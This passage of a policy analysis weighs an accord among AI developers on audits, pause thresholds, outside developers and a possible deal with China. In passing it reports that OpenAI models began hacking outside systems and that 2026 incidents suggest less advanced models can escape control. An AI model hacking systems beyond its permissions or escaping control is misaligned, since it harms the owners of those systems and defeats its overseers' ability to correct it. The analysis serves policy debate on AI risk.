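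The outside audits might work well. On the day the companies signed the accord, Basu recounts, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Such warnings would be harder to ignore if a board committee heard them directly from an outside auditor. The auditors could also become the inspectors that a pause would need, since they would already be inside the companies. But the accord does not require anyone to publish the audit results, so rivals would see them only if the companies shared them.

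The regular meetings could also be useful because developers still lack a common definition of the thresholds at which they might stop. Gan cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns. US Justice Department guidance applies the rule of reason to qualifying work on standards, so developers are on firmer legal ground defining a threshold together than agreeing to stop when they reach it.

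### Developers outside an agreement

Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave out developers in China and anyone building on models that the public can download. How much this matters depends on how far behind they are. Suppose the companies in an agreement pause for *D* months, while the best developer outside it is *m* months behind and continues at its usual speed. The pause then delays the next dangerous capability by *D* or *m* months, whichever is smaller. If the outsider is six months behind, a four-month pause delays the capability by four months, but a year's pause delays it by only six. For the other six months of that year, a developer that never agreed to any safety terms is the most capable in the world.

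*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the best downloadable models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. On that estimate, American companies could gain a few months by pausing alone, but they would use up their lead. They might gain more time if outsiders have been progressing partly by imitating American models, because a pause would leave them with nothing new to imitate. The gap could also shrink, since Axios reported in July that American developers and policymakers saw Chinese downloadable models closing it.

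Whether restraint helps also depends on the type of danger. If the danger is that novices will use a model to make biological weapons, withholding other models is pointless once one with that ability can be downloaded, and no later agreement can recall it. If the danger is that a developer will lose control of a model while training it, companies that stop may still remove the danger from their own training runs. Gan accordingly counts each developer's danger separately. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that only the most advanced developer creates danger, so a pause achieves nothing once a developer outside it has taken the lead. Which assumption is right probably depends on whether less advanced models can also escape control, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that they can.

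American companies could reduce the risk of losing their lead by agreeing to resume if a developer outside the agreement came within, say, three months of them. With an eight-month lead, they could then pause for about five months. This condition would make the pause easier to accept but also easier to end, because one foreign developer's progress would release all the American companies from their promises, much as French nuclear tests gave the Soviet Union an excuse to resume its own.

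The alternative is a deal that includes China. Some experts told Nolan they favoured one like nuclear arms control, with verification and limits on both sides. Anthropic's terms for a meaningful pause require developers in more than one country, so a purely American agreement might not be enough to trigger its offer. A deal with China faces obstacles on both sides. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and the Chinese authorities dismissed the case for a slowdown as fearmongering.

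*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* nevertheless argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke the race it fears. China's public dismissal of the danger does not refute this, because a government can dismiss the danger without racing. If the argument is right, American developers that cite China as their reason for refusing to slow down are responding to a race that China has not yet joined.
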